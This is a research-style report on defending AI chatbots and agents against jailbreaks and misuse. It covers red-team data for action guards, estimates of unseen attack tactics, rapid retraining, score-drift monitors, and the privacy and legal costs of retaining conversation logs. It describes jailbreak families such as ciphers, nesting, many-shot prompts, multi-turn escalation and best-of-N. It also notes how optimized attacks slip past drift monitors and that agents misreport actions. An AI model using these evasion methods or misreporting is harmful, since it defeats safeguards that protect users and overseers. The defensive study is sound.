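Real records have gaps that invented attacks can fill. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and can let the agent continue, ask the user for clarification or stop the action. They started with existing recordings of agents at work and sorted the violations by what went wrong and what caused it. Some kinds were rare or missing, such as failures in responding to an incident and violations prompted by something in the agent's stored memory.

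To fill the gaps, GPT-5.6 played a team of red-teamers and wrote 512 new unsafe recordings. Of these, 328 targeted mistakes the guard was making and 184 targeted types of violation with too few examples. Each came with a harmless version that was identical up to the decisive action, where one detail differed, such as who would receive a file, so the guard couldn't tell the two apart by learning that certain tasks look suspicious.

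Among the unsafe training examples, the share in which an agent misreported or omitted something important grew 7.9-fold, and the share involving pressure from stored memory grew 2.7-fold. Environmental harm and violations caused by flawed policies remained almost absent, so the red-teaming also left gaps.

Gu and colleagues report that adding the new recordings helped the guard catch more violations and interrupt harmless work less often. The tests didn't include any of the red-team recordings, so the guard wasn't just recognizing its training data. But the comparison seems to have removed the new recordings without replacing them, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from new kinds of violation and how much from more data. GPT-5.6 also reviewed the recordings it had written and could have missed its own mistakes.

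The original recordings show what agents did, not what users typed to attack them, but the same problem applies to jailbreak logs. If customers have only just begun connecting an assistant to their email, the log will contain few attempts to misuse that connection. A red team can test it on the first day, but nobody knows how common the team's invented attacks will be, so the developer has to guess how much effort to spend defending against them.

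### Estimating the share of unseen attacks

A provider can estimate how much its log is missing without knowing what the missing attacks look like. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of tactics that appear exactly once:

share of next attacks that use an unseen tactic ≈ tactics seen exactly once ÷ total attacks

Suppose a provider has logged 10,000 attacks, and 800 of them use a tactic that appears nowhere else in the log. Dividing 800 by 10,000 gives an estimate that about 8% of the next attacks should use a tactic the provider has never seen. Coverage would be about 92%.

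To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 10,000 logged attacks had arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if its tactic appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 800 attacks, or 8%. If the next attack comes from the same mix, its chance of being a surprise is also about 8%.

The estimate depends on how the provider defines a tactic. It will probably be close to zero if the provider sorts attacks into a few broad families, because each family will appear many times, but it could approach 100% if each new wording counts as a separate tactic. A sensible rule is to count two attacks as the same tactic if a classifier trained on one would usually catch the other.

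Repeated attempts can make the estimate too low. Someone who comes up with a new tactic often tries it several times in one session. The tactic then appears in the log more than once, so it doesn't count toward the 800, even though only one person has thought of it. Counting each tactic once per user would fix this, but the provider would have to link attacks to accounts. The estimate also covers only the attacks the provider noticed.

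A developer can apply the formula to synthetic attacks, but the result describes the generator's attacks, not those of real users. If a model keeps producing the same 50 tactics, none of them will appear just once, and the estimate of unseen tactics will be zero. That would show only that the generator had stopped producing new tactics. To estimate coverage of real attacks, the developer needs at least a sample of them to compare with the synthetic collection.

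The biggest problem is that attackers adapt. The Good-Turing estimate assumes the next attacks will come from the same mix as earlier ones, but a defense changes the mix. Suppose the provider trains a classifier on its log and starts blocking the known tactics. If half the people who would have used those tactics switch to new ones, the share of attacks that use unseen tactics rises from 8% to 54%. One successful new jailbreak posted on a forum could have a similar effect within days.

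Even if attackers don't adapt, the 8% of attacks that use unseen tactics can make up most of those that succeed. Suppose the classifier stops 99% of attacks that use known tactics and 30% of those that use new ones. Out of 10,000 attacks, 92 with known tactics and 560 with new ones would get past it. The new tactics would account for 86% of the attacks that got through, and the provider could stop more of these only by learning about the new tactics quickly.

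## How quickly a defense can learn a new attack

A provider's response time runs from the first use of a new attack until the provider starts blocking it. Someone first has to notice the attack and obtain an example. The provider then produces variants of the example, retrains its classifier on them, checks the new version for false positives and deploys it. Most of these steps don't need a stored user conversation.

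| Step | What the provider needs | Are stored conversations necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | A sign that the defense failed | Not if somebody reports it, but usually if the provider has to find it in past traffic |
| Obtain an example | One working attack | No, a bounty report, forum post or red-team attack will do |
| Produce variants | The example and a language model | No |
| Retrain | The variants, older attacks and harmless text | No |
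| Check false positives | Harmless requests that resemble current traffic | No, if the provider can test on live traffic without blocking anyone |
| Deploy | A version that passed the checks | No |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long several of these steps take at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guard classifier to businesses. Security staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and automated checks take another three. Training takes six hours, which brings the total to 16. Two of the six rounds in the study needed about eight more hours of corrective training. When Sangfor's staff did all of this by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours.

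These figures measure time from when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time attackers had already been using it. They also seem to leave out the release review before a new version goes live. Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreaks from customer feedback, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They write up each technique with illustrative examples, so they don't necessarily have to catch 30 customers using it.

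Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives longer estimates. The company expected that it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might require weeks or months of work on new defenses. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted in 2026 lets graders raise a jailbreak's rating when no near-term fix exists.

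A provider that retrains quickly can still be slow to respond to new risks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty program. The safety case still allows the developer a month to notice and reduce a growing risk, though that figure is only a placeholder.

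### Learning from one example

The best-known evidence that a defender can learn from very few examples comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024). The paper pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly instead of trying to build a fixed defense that resists everything.

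To test this, they built a benchmark from six families of attack:

- An attacker model keeps revising its prompt until one works.
- The attacker nests the forbidden request inside another task, such as completing a script.
- The attacker persuades the model to add a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing.
- The attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers.
- The attacker moves toward the forbidden subject over several turns.
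- The attacker writes the request in a cipher.

Each attack family had a version the defense could learn from and a variant that appeared only in the final test. In the cipher family, for example, the defense learned from two kinds of code and was then tested on a third. The researchers ran every attack on 100 harmful requests for training and on two different sets of 100 for testing.

Peng and colleagues started with as few as one successful attack from each family. In a step they call proliferation, a language model summarized the attack's strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per family. They gave these attempts, along with harmless prompts from WildChat, to five defenses. The defenses protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a guard classifier on its input.

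| Defense | How it uses the examples | Attack success on the versions it learned from | Attack success on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the guard classifier | Fell by a factor of more than 240 | Fell by a factor of more than 15 |
| Text patterns | A language model writes filters that match the attacks | Fell by a factor of more than 15 | Fell, but much less |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | Fell | Fell, but much less |
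| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Fell | Fell, and held up better than the two defenses above |
| Protective text | Adds wording to the user's prompt to neutralize the attack | Fell | Fell, sometimes by more than on the learned versions |

Most of the fine-tuned guard's success depended on the generated variants. When the researchers gave it one real example per family and repeated it, attacks across the two test sets succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success by roughly 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

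The fine-tuned guard barely increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. This result makes the guard look slightly better than it is, because the researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady and had trained it on other WildChat prompts. The original guard had probably never been trained on WildChat.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could identify a jailbroken answer after sending it, perhaps with a slow classifier or a human reviewer. The benchmark therefore skips the hardest step for a provider without logs. They also wrote the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated defense and look for its weaknesses. The experiment shows that one example can be enough for retraining, but not how soon a provider would get that example.

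### Later results with few examples

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the human from the process. Their small classifier measures how far each prompt lies from its original training data, treats a distant enough prompt as a possible new jailbreak, and updates itself on that single prompt. They tested it on ten kinds of attack, with 50 prompts of each kind held out. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although some attacks took up to 38. Role-play and other templates were easy to learn, while encoded text and requests in Zulu were harder.

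The classifier lost little of its earlier performance. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed around 85 out of 100 when the updates changed only a small set of added parameters, compared with 80 when they changed the whole model. But the researchers updated it only on real attacks. In use, it would also flag unusual but harmless prompts, and would then learn to block them. The held-out tests also contained no harmless prompts in encoded text or Zulu, so they don't measure how often the classifier would wrongly block them.

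Sangfor's tests also showed that this detection method can miss new attacks. Yang and colleagues reported that their detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks in their own test. When Ming and colleagues tried the method on six new threats from Sangfor's traffic, it never triggered on two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats.

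Retraining itself worked well at Sangfor. On role-play prompts, the old classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, the old classifier blocked too few, and the update raised detection from 42.6% to 98.9%. The tests used real production traffic, which makes them more convincing than a benchmark of generated attacks.

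From April to June 2026, Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system twice failed to fix it because its generator models wrote poor examples in that language. The system handles only single-turn exchanges, so it can't learn an attack that unfolds over a long conversation. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to keep out poisoned examples like those Huang and colleagues used against the 2024 method.

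A defender can save more time by not retraining. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads each finished task. If the agent did something harmful, another model uses the failure to write a rule for what to check and how to respond. The system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions on later tasks, so a new rule can take effect on the next task.

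The researchers tested the learned rules against attackers that kept revising their prompts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, one such attack succeeded 50% of the time without a defense, 35.2% with the best competing defense and 7.8% with the learned rules. The advantage was smaller on stronger models. On Kimi K3, the rates were 28.1%, 13.9% and 10.5%. The rules also lowered the DeepSeek agent's score on one set of harmless tasks from 67.3 to 63.1.

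This method needs no engineers or training run, but the judge has to see the whole task, and the system keeps a record of each harmful task. The system also has no rule against a new kind of attack until the first one succeeds. Each rule takes effect immediately, so nobody checks it for false positives first, and adding a check would slow the method down.

*DARWIN* (2026) instead describes a system that tries to anticipate attacks. An attack generator keeps developing new strategies, and a guard classifier trains continuously on the results. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, a figure that doesn't account for false alarms. The provider doesn't have to notice new attacks, but the system works only for those that the generator invents before real users do.

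### Noticing an attack from classifier scores

A provider that deletes all conversations can still keep the scores its classifier gave them. If a new attack becomes popular, the mix of scores may change even if nobody has labeled any prompts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested several ways to detect such a change.

The main method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 95% of normal prompts score 0.2 or less but only 70% of the latest 100 do, the difference at that score is 0.25. The system raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a preset threshold.

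Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change in the prompts, including paraphrased harmful requests and algorithm-generated suffixes. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 of the new kind, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream of harmless prompts caused none. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. All 800 streams that switched set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of tests failed because of false alarms.

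The delay was 40 prompts when nearly every prompt after the switch was part of the change. In a simulation that mixed attacks with harmless requests, the same method detected attacks at least 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of traffic. Another method, which adds up small deviations over a longer period, reached the same detection rate with attacks at 4% of traffic, but took about 930 prompts. In the earlier example of 300 jailbreak attempts among 10 million requests, attacks were 0.003% of traffic. A provider might do better by tracking each account's scores separately, but it would then have to keep some information about each user between requests.

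Harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong switched from uniform test prompts to a mixture meant to resemble production traffic, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The provider would need real traffic to recalibrate, though it could keep just the scores.

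As with active learning, the biggest weakness of monitoring score drift is that a good jailbreak gets a low score. Leong tested the monitor on a stream of 22 attacks that an algorithm had optimized to fool one of the classifiers. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks looked as safe as normal traffic. Score drift is therefore better at revealing a wave of clumsy attempts than a jailbreak that works.

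A second classifier can help, because an attack designed to fool one model may not fool another. Of 49 optimized attacks that the first classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard's scores differed enough to flag 37. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. This check works on individual prompts, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But at a 0.7% false-positive rate, 10 million requests a day would produce about 70,000 false alarms.

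Even a correct drift alarm doesn't give the provider an example of the new attack. If the text has already been deleted, the provider knows only that something changed. It could ask red-teamers to look for the cause or, if its agreements with customers allow it, save suspicious exchanges from then on.

### One attack, two providers

Suppose two providers run the same model and face the same new role-play attack. One keeps conversations for 30 days and scans them every night with a slow, accurate classifier. The other keeps no conversations and pays bounties for jailbreaks. The attack succeeds ten times a day at each company, and both need two days to turn an example into a working block. All the numbers here are invented.

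| Event | Provider with 30-day logs | Provider with no logs and a bounty program |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the attack | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Provider notices | Day 4, when the nightly scan flags a conversation | Day 12, when a bounty hunter reports the same attack |
| Provider has an example | Day 4, from the log | Day 12, from the report |
| Variants and retraining finished | Day 5 | Day 13 |
| False-positive check finished, block deployed | Day 6 | Day 14 |
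| Successful uses before the block | 60 | 140 |

The whole difference comes from noticing the attack eight days sooner. The second provider would prevent about 13 successful uses if it cut its two days of engineering to Sangfor's 16 hours, and 80 if it learned of the attack on day 4.

But logs give an earlier warning only if the nightly scan catches the attack. If a bounty hunter found the attack five days before any criminal did, the second provider would block it three days before its first use. A provider can also both keep logs and pay bounties. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitoring on the systems that bounty hunters attack, to measure how well it detects people getting past the defenses. This is a sensible test because the company can check the monitor's alerts against known attacks.

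How much an eight-day delay matters also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expected someone developing a biological or chemical weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so blocking a jailbreak within days could interrupt the project. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help. Peng and colleagues likewise warned against relying on rapid response when a single answer could cause serious harm.

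Logs also help when a provider learns of an attack some other way. Suppose both providers learn of the role-play from the same report on day 12 and block it on day 14. The provider with logs can run its new classifier over stored conversations and find that the attack had been used since day 0. It can see which accounts used it and what they obtained, then ban the attackers or warn a customer whose credentials were stolen. It can also add the attackers' variations to its training data. The provider without logs can count how often its new classifier triggers from day 14 onward, but it can't investigate the 140 earlier successes.

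Such a search has to be very precise. At 10 million requests a day, a 30-day log contains 300 million requests. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 300,000 harmless ones, far too many for people to review to find 140 attacks. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags one request in a million would leave reviewers with about 300 false alarms, but it would probably miss some reworded attacks.

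The search also can't go back further than the log. If the report arrived on day 40, the provider would already have deleted the conversations from the first ten days. Posted jailbreaks can keep working for months, so a provider with a 30-day log may be able to tell that an attack was in use but not who used it first.

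## The privacy cost of each source

A provider with a 30-day log can identify who used an attack before it was first reported, but only because it has stored everyone else's conversations too. In the earlier example of 300 attacks among 10 million daily requests, the log would hold about 33,000 harmless requests for every attack. Paid testers, public forums and language models supply attacks with much less loss of privacy, although each source can still expose somebody.

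### What users disclose

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves and others. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats that also supplied many of WildTeaming's tactics. A commercial tool searched the text for personal identifiers, such as names, email addresses and account numbers. It found at least one in more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already used another tool to remove such identifiers.

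The tool often found identifiers in routine work, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code, probably because people paste in whole letters and files. One piece of pasted code included its author's full name and work email address.

The 70% figure overstates how often users exposed real people. Most of the identifiers were names of people or organizations, and many WildChat users asked for stories, where the tool couldn't tell invented characters from real people. But the tool also missed a lot that people would want to keep private. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that doesn't count as an identifier, such as sexual preferences or drug use. For example, the tool detected nothing when one user asked how much cannabis to put in a drink.

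Jailbreak attempts contain personal information too. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many in which the attacker tried to get someone's phone number or home address from the model. A log of attacks can therefore include the names of intended victims, who may never have used the chatbot.

WildChat may not be typical of providers' logs. Its users agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and some may have chosen the site to keep erotic or forbidden requests off their own OpenAI accounts. A provider's log might contain less of that material and more messages from people who assume nobody else will read them.

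### Who reads the conversations, and how long they last

OpenAI says authorized staff and outside contractors may open consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out of model improvement but not of abuse and security investigations. The company logs every access.

Contractors also read chats that nobody has flagged. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. This work is separate from safety review, but it suggests what human readers can see. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself. OpenAI first uses a model to try to remove personal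 information, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic also uses human reviewers to improve its models, but only on chats from users who have opted in, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

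Safety review can be more intrusive than this kind of quality review. An investigator who wants to ban an attacker needs to know which account sent the messages, so the username can't be removed.

The table shows how long OpenAI and Anthropic keep consumer chats, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy* (2026), and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

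| Type of chat | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons | Up to 30 more days, with similar exceptions |
| Chat that the user allows the company to train on | A de-identified copy may outlast deletion, with no stated limit | Up to five years, de-identified |
| Chat flagged or banned for breaking the rules | May keep it longer, with no stated limit | Up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven |

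OpenAI's temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, can stay on its systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic may keep a deleted Claude conversation for two years if a classifier has flagged it, much longer than the month a user might expect. Anthropic says it also keeps classifier results for business customers with zero data retention.

### Court orders, breaches and trained models

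A court can override a company's promise to delete conversations after 30 days. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on May 13, 2025, the court ordered the company to preserve logs it would normally have deleted. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the answers OpenAI's models gave to API customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve.

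OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. Under a deal with the news outlets, it still had to preserve older data from outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as well as new outputs from certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI said that it was still storing some user data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

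The news outlets also wanted to examine conversations, and on November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. She refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In her view, OpenAI hadn't shown that users' privacy was at risk, since the company would de-identify the logs and a protective order was in place. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The 20 million logs are a small sample of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

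The case is ongoing. In July 2026, the news outlets asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly withholding datasets and logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accused it of deleting conversation logs. In early November, the parties were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

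The lawsuit isn't about jailbreaks, so a provider that keeps conversations to catch attackers could have to disclose them in an unrelated dispute. De-identification and a protective order limit the harm from that disclosure, but a protective order won't stop a thief who breaks into the provider's systems, and the thief may get the account names too. A breach exposes whatever the provider is holding at the time, so halving the retention period roughly halves the number of conversations at risk. An attack log is much smaller than a full log, but its contents are more damaging because each conversation is marked as a suspected attack.

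Deletion can also come too late if a model has already trained on the text. Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat doesn't remove it from models the company has already trained. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that language models memorize some of their training data and can reveal it later.

The privacy risk of training on user messages depends on the type of model. A persistent user might get a chatbot to repeat a memorized address. A guard classifier that returns only a score can't repeat text, though someone who already had a copy of a message might be able to infer from the score whether the classifier had trained on it. They would learn little else. A model trained on logged attacks to write new ones is riskier than a classifier because it is trained to produce text similar to those logs.

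### Innocent people in the attack log

An attack log contains whatever a classifier flagged, including its mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 conversations, each from a different user, and 20% of the flags are correct. The provider then stores 200 attacks along with conversations from 800 innocent users.

The share could be much worse. In the earlier example with 10 million requests a day, only one flag in 36 was correct. If that provider stored every flagged request for two years, it would accumulate about 7.5 million, including 7.3 million harmless ones. A provider may also store more than the request that was flagged. If a nurse discusses a patient for an hour and then asks what dose of a drug would be fatal, that question could trigger a classifier and send the whole conversation to the log.

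These mistakes affect chemists, security researchers and crime writers more than most people, because they are much more likely to ask questions that resemble attacks. Unless the provider bans or warns them, they may never learn that it has flagged them, so they can't ask it to correct the mistake.

A second check before storage would reduce the number of innocent conversations the provider keeps. Suppose a better classifier reviews the 1,000 flagged conversations while they are still in memory, keeping 90% of the attacks and discarding 90% of the false alarms. The provider would store 180 attacks and 80 innocent conversations, so the innocent share would fall from 80% to 31%. Human reviewers might do better, but they would have to read all 800 innocent conversations to clear them.

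Removing harmless conversations from the log also improves the defense. If engineers train a classifier on all 1,000 conversations as examples of attacks, it will learn to block more legitimate users, such as nurses and novelists.

### Testers and people who post jailbreaks

Paid testers know they are attacking a model and that its owner will keep what they write. They can also attack a system filled with invented records, as Gray Swan's contestants did when they tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's file. A customer log of the same attack might contain a real patient's diagnosis.

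Consent can still be weak. Someone who earns less than $2 per conversation, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, may accept terms that a better-paid person would refuse. Consent to one use doesn't imply consent to others. A tester who agrees to help a company fix its model might object to seeing the conversation in a public dataset.

Developers often know more about testers than about ordinary users. OpenAI's biology bounty requires applicants to identify themselves, and a program that pays prizes usually needs payment details too. These records can link a named person to a working method of getting dangerous information from a model. A criminal could use them to find people to recruit or threaten. Developers can reduce the risk by storing identities separately from attacks and deleting the identities once they no longer need them for payments, taxes or security checks.

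To find out whether an attack worked, testers also have to read what the model produces, which may include graphic violence, sexual abuse or insults about a group they belong to. Anthropic's crowdworkers could choose their own topics, so they could avoid the ones they found most upsetting. A developer can also limit how long people work on disturbing material and use an automated judge for the most obvious cases. Relying on logs wouldn't remove this problem, because the people who label users' attacks read similar material and may have less choice about the subject.

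People who post jailbreaks on forums have chosen to make the text public, but they haven't chosen to let a company train on it. They lose fairly little privacy if the defender copies only the prompt and its date, leaving out the username, which a classifier doesn't need. Tracking how one person refines jailbreaks over several months reveals more about that person.

### What synthetic data can leak

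Synthetic attacks can contain real people's information if they were generated from a real conversation. Suppose the insurance firm's provider gives a language model the employee's successful prompt and asks for 1,000 variants. If the prompt named the colleague whose email account the employee wanted to open, many of the variants might name the colleague too. The provider could then delete the original conversation on schedule and still have hundreds of copies of the name in its training data. This repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize the name.

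The privacy risk depends on how much of the original text reaches the generator. WildTeaming reused the tactics from logged attacks but not the requests, and a description such as "present the request as fiction" reveals little about the person who used it. HaloGuard's generator imitated whole prompts, some from real users, so more personal details could have carried over.

The generator can also leak information. If it memorized a real person's address during training, it might include that address when writing an attack that asks a chatbot to find someone. A developer that starts with written rules can avoid exposing its own customers, but not people whose details the generator learned in training. The developer can reduce this risk by searching the output for personal details, although the *Trust No Bot* results suggest that the search will miss some.

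A provider that keeps no logs may still rely on data that exposes other people's private information. Many developers use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, to set thresholds or measure false alarms. Its users agreed to publication, but the friends, clients and coworkers they mentioned did not. Nobody can fully delete a public dataset after 30 days, because other people have already downloaded it.

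### What data-protection law asks

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to stored prompts that relate to an identifiable person. It allows companies to keep attack logs if they can justify doing so. Two principles in Article 5 are especially relevant:

- **Purpose limitation:** a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and can't later use it in a way that is incompatible with them.
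- **Storage limitation:** it can keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

Under the first principle, a provider should make clear from the start that it uses conversations to detect misuse. OpenAI does this in its European policy, which lists preventing misuse as a purpose and mentions monitoring content. Training a guard classifier fits that purpose better than training the next chatbot does. If the provider wants to use old conversations for a new purpose, Article 6 requires it to consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards apply.

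The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for storage, but Article 13 requires companies to tell people how long they will keep their data or, if that isn't possible, how they will decide. Anthropic tells users it keeps flagged chats for up to two years. OpenAI lists factors it considers, such as the sensitivity of the information and the potential harm from a leak, so a user with a banned account can't tell when OpenAI will delete their data.

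In September 2025, as Constantin explains, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before it passes their data to anyone else, even if the recipient can't identify them. Removing usernames before contractors read the chats therefore doesn't by itself exempt a provider from telling users.

A company also needs a legal ground for processing the data. The most likely one for attack logs is legitimate interests, which Article 6 allows when the processing is necessary for a legitimate aim and people's rights and interests don't outweigh it. In an earlier version of its European policy, from June 2026, OpenAI relied on this ground for training on users' content, partly to improve the models' safety.

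Recital 49, part of the GDPR's explanatory text, recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. This clearly covers defending against an attempt to make an assistant open a colleague's email. It is less clear that it covers defending against someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapon instructions, because that attack may not compromise any network or stored data. The provider could still argue that it has a legitimate interest in protecting the weapon's potential victims, but the recital would support that argument less.

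Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions that allow a company to process such data. In the *Trust No Bot* sample, healthcare came up in 4.1% of conversations. A provider that stores every conversation will store some of this data, so it may need another justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the processing in the public interest.

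When a business such as an insurance firm rents a model, it normally decides why to process its employees' data, and the provider follows its instructions. If the provider keeps conversations for its own safety purposes, it becomes legally responsible for that decision.

### Is retention proportionate?

The strongest argument for keeping conversations is that they could help stop rare attacks that could kill many people. Someone developing a biological weapon might ask a long series of questions that each look harmless, and a program can connect them only if the provider has kept something from the earlier ones. For most users, the loss of privacy from a 30-day log that software scans and almost nobody reads may be small, and helping to stop even one such attack could easily outweigh it.

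A careful attacker may never look like one in the provider's logs, and could also spread the questions across several providers or run an open-weight model privately. The provider still stores everyone else's conversations, which exposes them to breaches and lawsuits. People who know this may stop asking about an illness or a legal problem, and false-positive rates don't measure that effect.

The danger of biological weapons doesn't justify keeping every chat in an attack log. Anthropic can keep a chat for up to two years if its systems flag it as violating the usage policy, even when the violation is much less serious. A provider could match the retention period to the harm, keeping possible weapons cases long enough to investigate them and deleting most other flagged chats within days. It could also require a second classifier to confirm each flag before storing the chat.

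Training data is a weak reason to store all traffic, since paid testers may be able to supply the examples a defender needs. Detecting slow attacks and finding earlier uses of a newly discovered attack are better reasons. If a provider could do both without keeping the text, it would be much harder to argue that storing everyone's conversations is necessary.

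## Detecting misuse without the provider keeping conversations

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system meant to catch slow attacks without the provider keeping any of a business customer's conversations. Both systems still store text. In the strictest version of each, the customer controls the storage, and the provider's software analyzes the text for signs of misuse.

### What a check on one request misses

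If a guard classifier discards the text of each exchange after scoring it, it assesses every new request without using earlier ones. Attackers can exploit this by trying repeatedly, splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces, or using other people's accounts.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of repeated attempts. The attacker submits hundreds of slightly altered copies of one prompt, because any of them might succeed. A classifier may flag many of these copies. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse because harmless requests also trigger the classifier, but several flags on one account are much stronger evidence. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and each account sends 300 requests a month, only about one harmless account in 65,000 would get five or more flags in a month by chance. This assumes that the classifier's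 mistakes are independent, but they often aren't, since a chemist, for example, might trigger it every week for the same innocent reason.

A provider could delete every conversation, keep a running total of flags for each account, and still notice someone whose requests it had blocked forty times. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Split tasks are harder to detect because each piece may get a low score, which leaves no high scores to count. In an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, reported by Axios, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might ask either question. To connect the two conversations, a program needs their text or some record of what they were about.

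AI agents can split up work too. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Misuse of stolen accounts is hard to detect because each request looks ordinary on its own, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A question about network scanning is normal from a security company but odd from an insurance firm's claims department. A monitor can tell the difference only if it has some record of how the firm usually uses the model. If attackers coordinate several accounts, the monitor also has to link those accounts.

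### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

By early April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. On June 9, it began requiring all prompts and outputs on its Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention for at least part of their organization or do without the models. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

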